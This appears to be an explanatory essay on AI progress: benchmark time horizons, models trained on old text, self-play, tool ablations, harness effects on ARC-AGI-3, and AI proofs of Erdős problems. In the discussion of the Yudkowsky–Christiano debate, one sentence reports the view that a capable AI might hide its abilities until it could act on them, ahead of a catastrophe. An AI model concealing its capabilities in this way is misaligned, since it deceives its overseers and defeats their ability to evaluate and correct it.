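METR, which tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. It later corrected recent values downwards by up to 20 per cent, so the true pace was probably a little slower. This too looks like acceleration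 without a sudden jump. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a length the best systems reached in spring 2026, so its current tests would be poor at detecting a jump now.

How much should the smooth record count against the chimpanzee analogy? Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives equal odds to two views: that progress will stay smooth, and that there is a threshold somewhere in the 100 index points above GPT-4, equally likely to be anywhere in that range. AI has now covered about 41 of those points without a jump. The second view gave this a chance of 59 per cent and the first made it certain, so the probability of a threshold falls from 50 per cent to

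0.59/(0.59 + 1) ≈ 37 per cent.

That is some evidence against a threshold, but it doesn't refute the idea, because someone who had always placed the threshold above the level of today's systems would not need to change their mind.

Better evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be a small design change that gave a model several years' worth of progress across unrelated kinds of work, without a matching increase in computation or data. The evidence would be stronger still if slightly weaker versions of the model lacked the new abilities altogether and rival laboratories took years to catch up. Christiano's view would gain support if half-reliable systems did much of the world's valuable work before fully reliable ones arrived, and if competitors kept matching each advance within months. AI systems that speed up AI research would fit either view until it became clear how steeply the returns rise.

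Economic figures will be less useful for deciding between Yudkowsky and Christiano than they seem. Yudkowsky expects regulators to delay useful products, and thinks a capable AI might hide its abilities until it could act on them, so he too predicts ordinary growth until shortly before the end of the world. Christiano's forecast is riskier, because it would be proved wrong if world output ever doubled in one year without first having doubled over an earlier four-year period.

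## How much of what AI systems do comes from inherited knowledge and tools?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, skip most of the slow accumulation of knowledge that humans went through. Developers train them for just a few months to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, so a finished model can draw on calculus, metallurgy and chess openings.

Many AI systems also have tools. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a program or searching a library, and uses the result to choose the next one. Some agents also keep notes or hand parts of a job to other agents. A high score from such a system doesn't show how much the model itself contributed. If Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human power also applies to machines, text and tools should account for most of the system's performance. Researchers can test this by removing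 some of the text or tools.

### Models trained on old books

One method is to change what a model inherits and keep everything else the same. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, trained on text from the web. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The old-text model did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap.

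The most interesting test was programming, because nobody had written about digital computers by 1930. The researchers showed a series of old-text models a few short Python programs and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. These models solved far fewer problems than their modern counterparts, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improve slowly as the models get larger, but most of a modern model's apparent programming ability seems to depend on training on a great deal of code.

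Part of the deficit comes from poor computer transcriptions of scanned old books. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the raw transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on text that people had transcribed. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Later knowledge also leaks into the training text through misdated documents and modern footnotes, and an earlier version of the model could identify who was president of the United States in 1936.

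Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took stricter precautions in *A Language Model from 1913*. When they taught their model, TypewriterLM, to follow instructions, they accepted only answers built from the words of an old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". The table shows the percentage of school science questions that each of several models answered correctly.

| Model | Latest text | Size (billions of adjustable numbers) | Easy questions | Hard questions |
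|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43 | 28 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 56 | 36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 51 | 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77 | 52 |

Qwen3-4B is much smaller than talkie and does far better, but it was also trained on far more text, so the table can't show how much the date alone matters.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested the harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Failure would mean little at present, because a modern model as weak as these historical ones couldn't do original physics either. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion words and word fragments of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would still be too weak for a fair test.

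### Learning without the record

Self-play removes human examples altogether. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind gave a program called AlphaGo Zero the rules of the board game Go and had it play against itself, starting with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the older version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, which had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered openings that Go players had developed over centuries, and later replaced some of them with its own. When the team trained a similar network on human games instead, it predicted human moves better but played worse.

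In Go, then, a machine could do without thousands of years of human experience. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Someone learning to smelt copper has none of these advantages. Even in the computer game StarCraft II, DeepMind's researchers first trained their program on human games, because random play hardly ever leads to a sensible strategy.

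Nobody has produced anything like a general language model without training it on human data. Absolute Zero, a method published in 2025, has a model set itself programming puzzles and check its answers by running code. The model improved at coding and mathematics without any human examples of these puzzles. But it had already learned from the web before this training began, so the method removed human examples only from the last stage.

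In 2024 Jonathan Cook and colleagues tried to reproduce the inheritance itself by training simple agents in generations. Each generation could watch the one before and also explore alone. Later generations did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime, but only when training balanced copying with independent discovery, much as in the simulations of human culture. The experiment shows that machines can accumulate technique across generations. It doesn't show how far this could go, because the tasks were small, such as remembering a sequence or finding goals on a grid.

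### One model, with and without tools

The clearest recent test of how much tools help AI systems comes from mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program checks every step. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave models theorems from advanced courses, along with ordinary written proofs, and asked for complete Lean versions. On 230 of these problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when working as an agent and 6 when answering in a single response. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 148 as an agent and 3 in a single response.

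When limited to a single response, the models had no tools and no second attempt, so the researchers next kept the loop and removed tools one at a time. The table shows how many of 72 problems each model solved. A code runner tests fragments of a proof, and a full build checks the whole project.

| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All (three runs) | 36 to 38 | 43 to 44 |
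| No special library search | 35 | 44 |
| No code runner | 36 | 45 |
| No full build | 24 | 39 |
| Neither code runner nor full build | 1 | 4 |
| File editing only | 1 | 1 |

Losing the special search made almost no difference to the models, which could still look through the library's files, but losing every way to test a proof was disastrous. The models therefore most needed a way to find out that they were wrong, as a novice toolmaker does by seeing that a blow has produced no flake.

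Models with the same tools still performed very differently. Nine models worked on the full set of 341 problems, with a limit of $200 per problem. All nine solved the same 129, while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model in the test, solved 281. Most of Astra's proofs relied on intermediate results and definitions that it had written itself. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider spread when 19 models had to answer multiple-choice questions by following citations from one research paper to another. With identical tools and budgets, the best model got 89 per cent right and the worst 13 per cent. The worst scored below chance because unfinished runs counted as wrong.

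How much a tool helps also depends on the task. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reports tests of a small model with 3 billion parameters. Removing its search engine cut its accuracy on factual questions from 46.9 to 14.4 per cent but slightly improved its accuracy in mathematics. Removing its code interpreter cut its mathematics accuracy from 60.5 to 42.8 per cent and barely changed its factual accuracy.

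One AI system can also pass knowledge to another through a tool. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote medical calculators for a smaller model, which only had to pick the right numbers out of a patient's notes. The smaller model could use the calculators without learning the formulas, just as most people can use a clock without knowing how it works. It was right 86.7 per cent of the time with the calculators and 69.5 per cent when it worked out the answer alone.

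Tools sometimes make a model's answers worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports a small experiment in which four models estimated statistics with and without web search. Search made the estimates worse overall and more than doubled the typical error of one strong model. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which a model has the correct value in memory but replaces it with a wrong one from the web. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research mathematics, GPT-5 did up to 10 per cent worse when it had a code interpreter, perhaps because it treated too many problems as programming exercises. The model itself has to supply the judgement needed to use a tool well.

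### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful case because its puzzle games are new to the models, so facts from books help relatively little. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people needed, then averages the results across levels and games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

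A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model what has happened, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the past the model can see at each step. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, used two harnesses. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, in per cent, for different settings of how much the model reasons before acting.

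| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Very high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The figures usually quoted, 62.7 and 99.9, are the best score on each harness and come from different settings. At maximum effort, the two harnesses are 36 points apart. The adapter also cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $17,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

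OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same finding.

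The Next Web's headline overstates what the harness contributes. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and plans no moves, and everything it preserves came from the model. The human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next, so the adapter gives the model something that people always have. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that every model faces the same conditions, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with only its own notes.

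Memory was also far from sufficient. With it, Sol reached only 38.3 per cent while Astra came close to 100. They played different sets of games, but that can't explain so large a difference. On the standard harness, Sol had scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7. Some news reports, including The Next Web's, compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, which credits the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. Better memory added 25 points to Sol's score and 36 to Astra's, so it does not account for a fixed share of the result.

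In another setup, where Astra could run its own programs, it made tools. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize describes a separate set of tools for each game. This is impressive tool making, but it isn't cumulative culture unless Astra starts later games with the tools it made for earlier ones. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

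### Results beyond the record

A model that only repeated inherited knowledge could never solve a problem that nobody had solved before, but it is easy to mistake finding an existing solution for producing a new one. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, replied that the model had found existing papers he hadn't known about (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

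Bloom later helped design a better test. He picked 68 important and difficult conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, one in 15 hours and the other in 16, and the other four solved none.

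In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. It succeeded in all six attempts at one problem and all four at another, so those solutions were not flukes. About 170 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026, updated in October) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by somebody, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. The original two therefore show what a model can do on a fixed budget, but no longer the limit of what AI can do. Success rates outside such tests are hard to judge. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that when OpenAI announced the ten results in August, it didn't disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

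These solutions went beyond the record but relied heavily on it. Epoch's agent had mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem shows how much a proof can depend on earlier results. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep known result that the written proof could cite. Human mathematicians depend on earlier work in the same way. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem. As in Lewis and Laland's simulation, the novelty came from combining existing techniques.

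Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, argue that a model's inheritance also limits what it can discover. Their theory starts from an old result in statistics. If 20 per cent of the statements in a sample occur exactly once, there is roughly a 20 per cent chance that the next statement from the same source will be new. A model that has learned how common such statements are should therefore produce unseen ones at about that rate, and some of these will be false. If a fraction γ of its plausible new statements are true, the expected ratio of discoveries to errors is

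γ/(1 − γ).

When one in ten is true, the model makes nine errors for each discovery.

The team then trained models on data with different shares of facts that occurred only once. Models that saw more of these facts made more discoveries in both materials science and gene regulation. A "discovery" meant exactly matching a result that became known after the model's training data ended, so people had already found every one. The theory also covers only single statements, not a long search with tools. A proof checker can easily reject the nine errors in mathematics, but ruling them out in metallurgy means building nine furnaces that don't work.

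### Were past intelligence explosions social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that it is a mistake to look for intelligence in a single mind. They say each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of thinking together rather than an upgrade to individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of this thinking into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, so the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. Language models learn from the products of this shared thinking, and the three researchers expect the next leap to come from large societies of people and AI agents. They want developers to put as much effort into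 institutions for agents as into the agents.

They also see social thinking inside individual models. Some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these often resemble a debate between people with different views. In an earlier study, members of the team found that encouraging these debates improved the answers. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made such debates more common.

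The history is one-sided because it leaves out the growth of the human brain and the part that individual learning played even in the simulations of culture. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. The debates inside a model are also weak evidence for the social view, because they take place in one network. If they count as social, so does one person weighing two options, and the social view no longer conflicts with the view that better individual reasoning matters.

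The main reply is that better individual reasoners also make better groups, but the evidence from people is mixed. Anita Woolley and colleagues, whom Evans and colleagues cite, found in 2010 that a group's performance across many tasks depended only weakly on its members' intelligence. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that individual intelligence explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues published a larger analysis, of 1,356 groups, and again found that how people worked together mattered more than their individual skill.

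For AI, the results of Arnal and colleagues favour the reply. Between them, the nine models solved 282 problems, only one more than Astra solved alone. However, the models worked separately, and the weaker ones might have contributed more by sharing ideas.

Adding copies of the same model may not help much either. Suppose each copy has a chance *p* of solving a problem, the copies succeed or fail independently, and a checker recognises a correct answer. Then *N* copies succeed with probability

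1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds is 63 per cent. Doubling either the number of copies or *p* raises this to 87 per cent. But copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. When Arnal's team ran two models three times each on 72 problems, each model got the same result every time on 69 of them. Extra copies would then add much less than the formula implies, whereas a better model improves every copy. A division of labour could still achieve things that separate attempts can't. To test this, researchers could give the same total budget to one agent and to an organised group, first with a weak model and then with a strong one.
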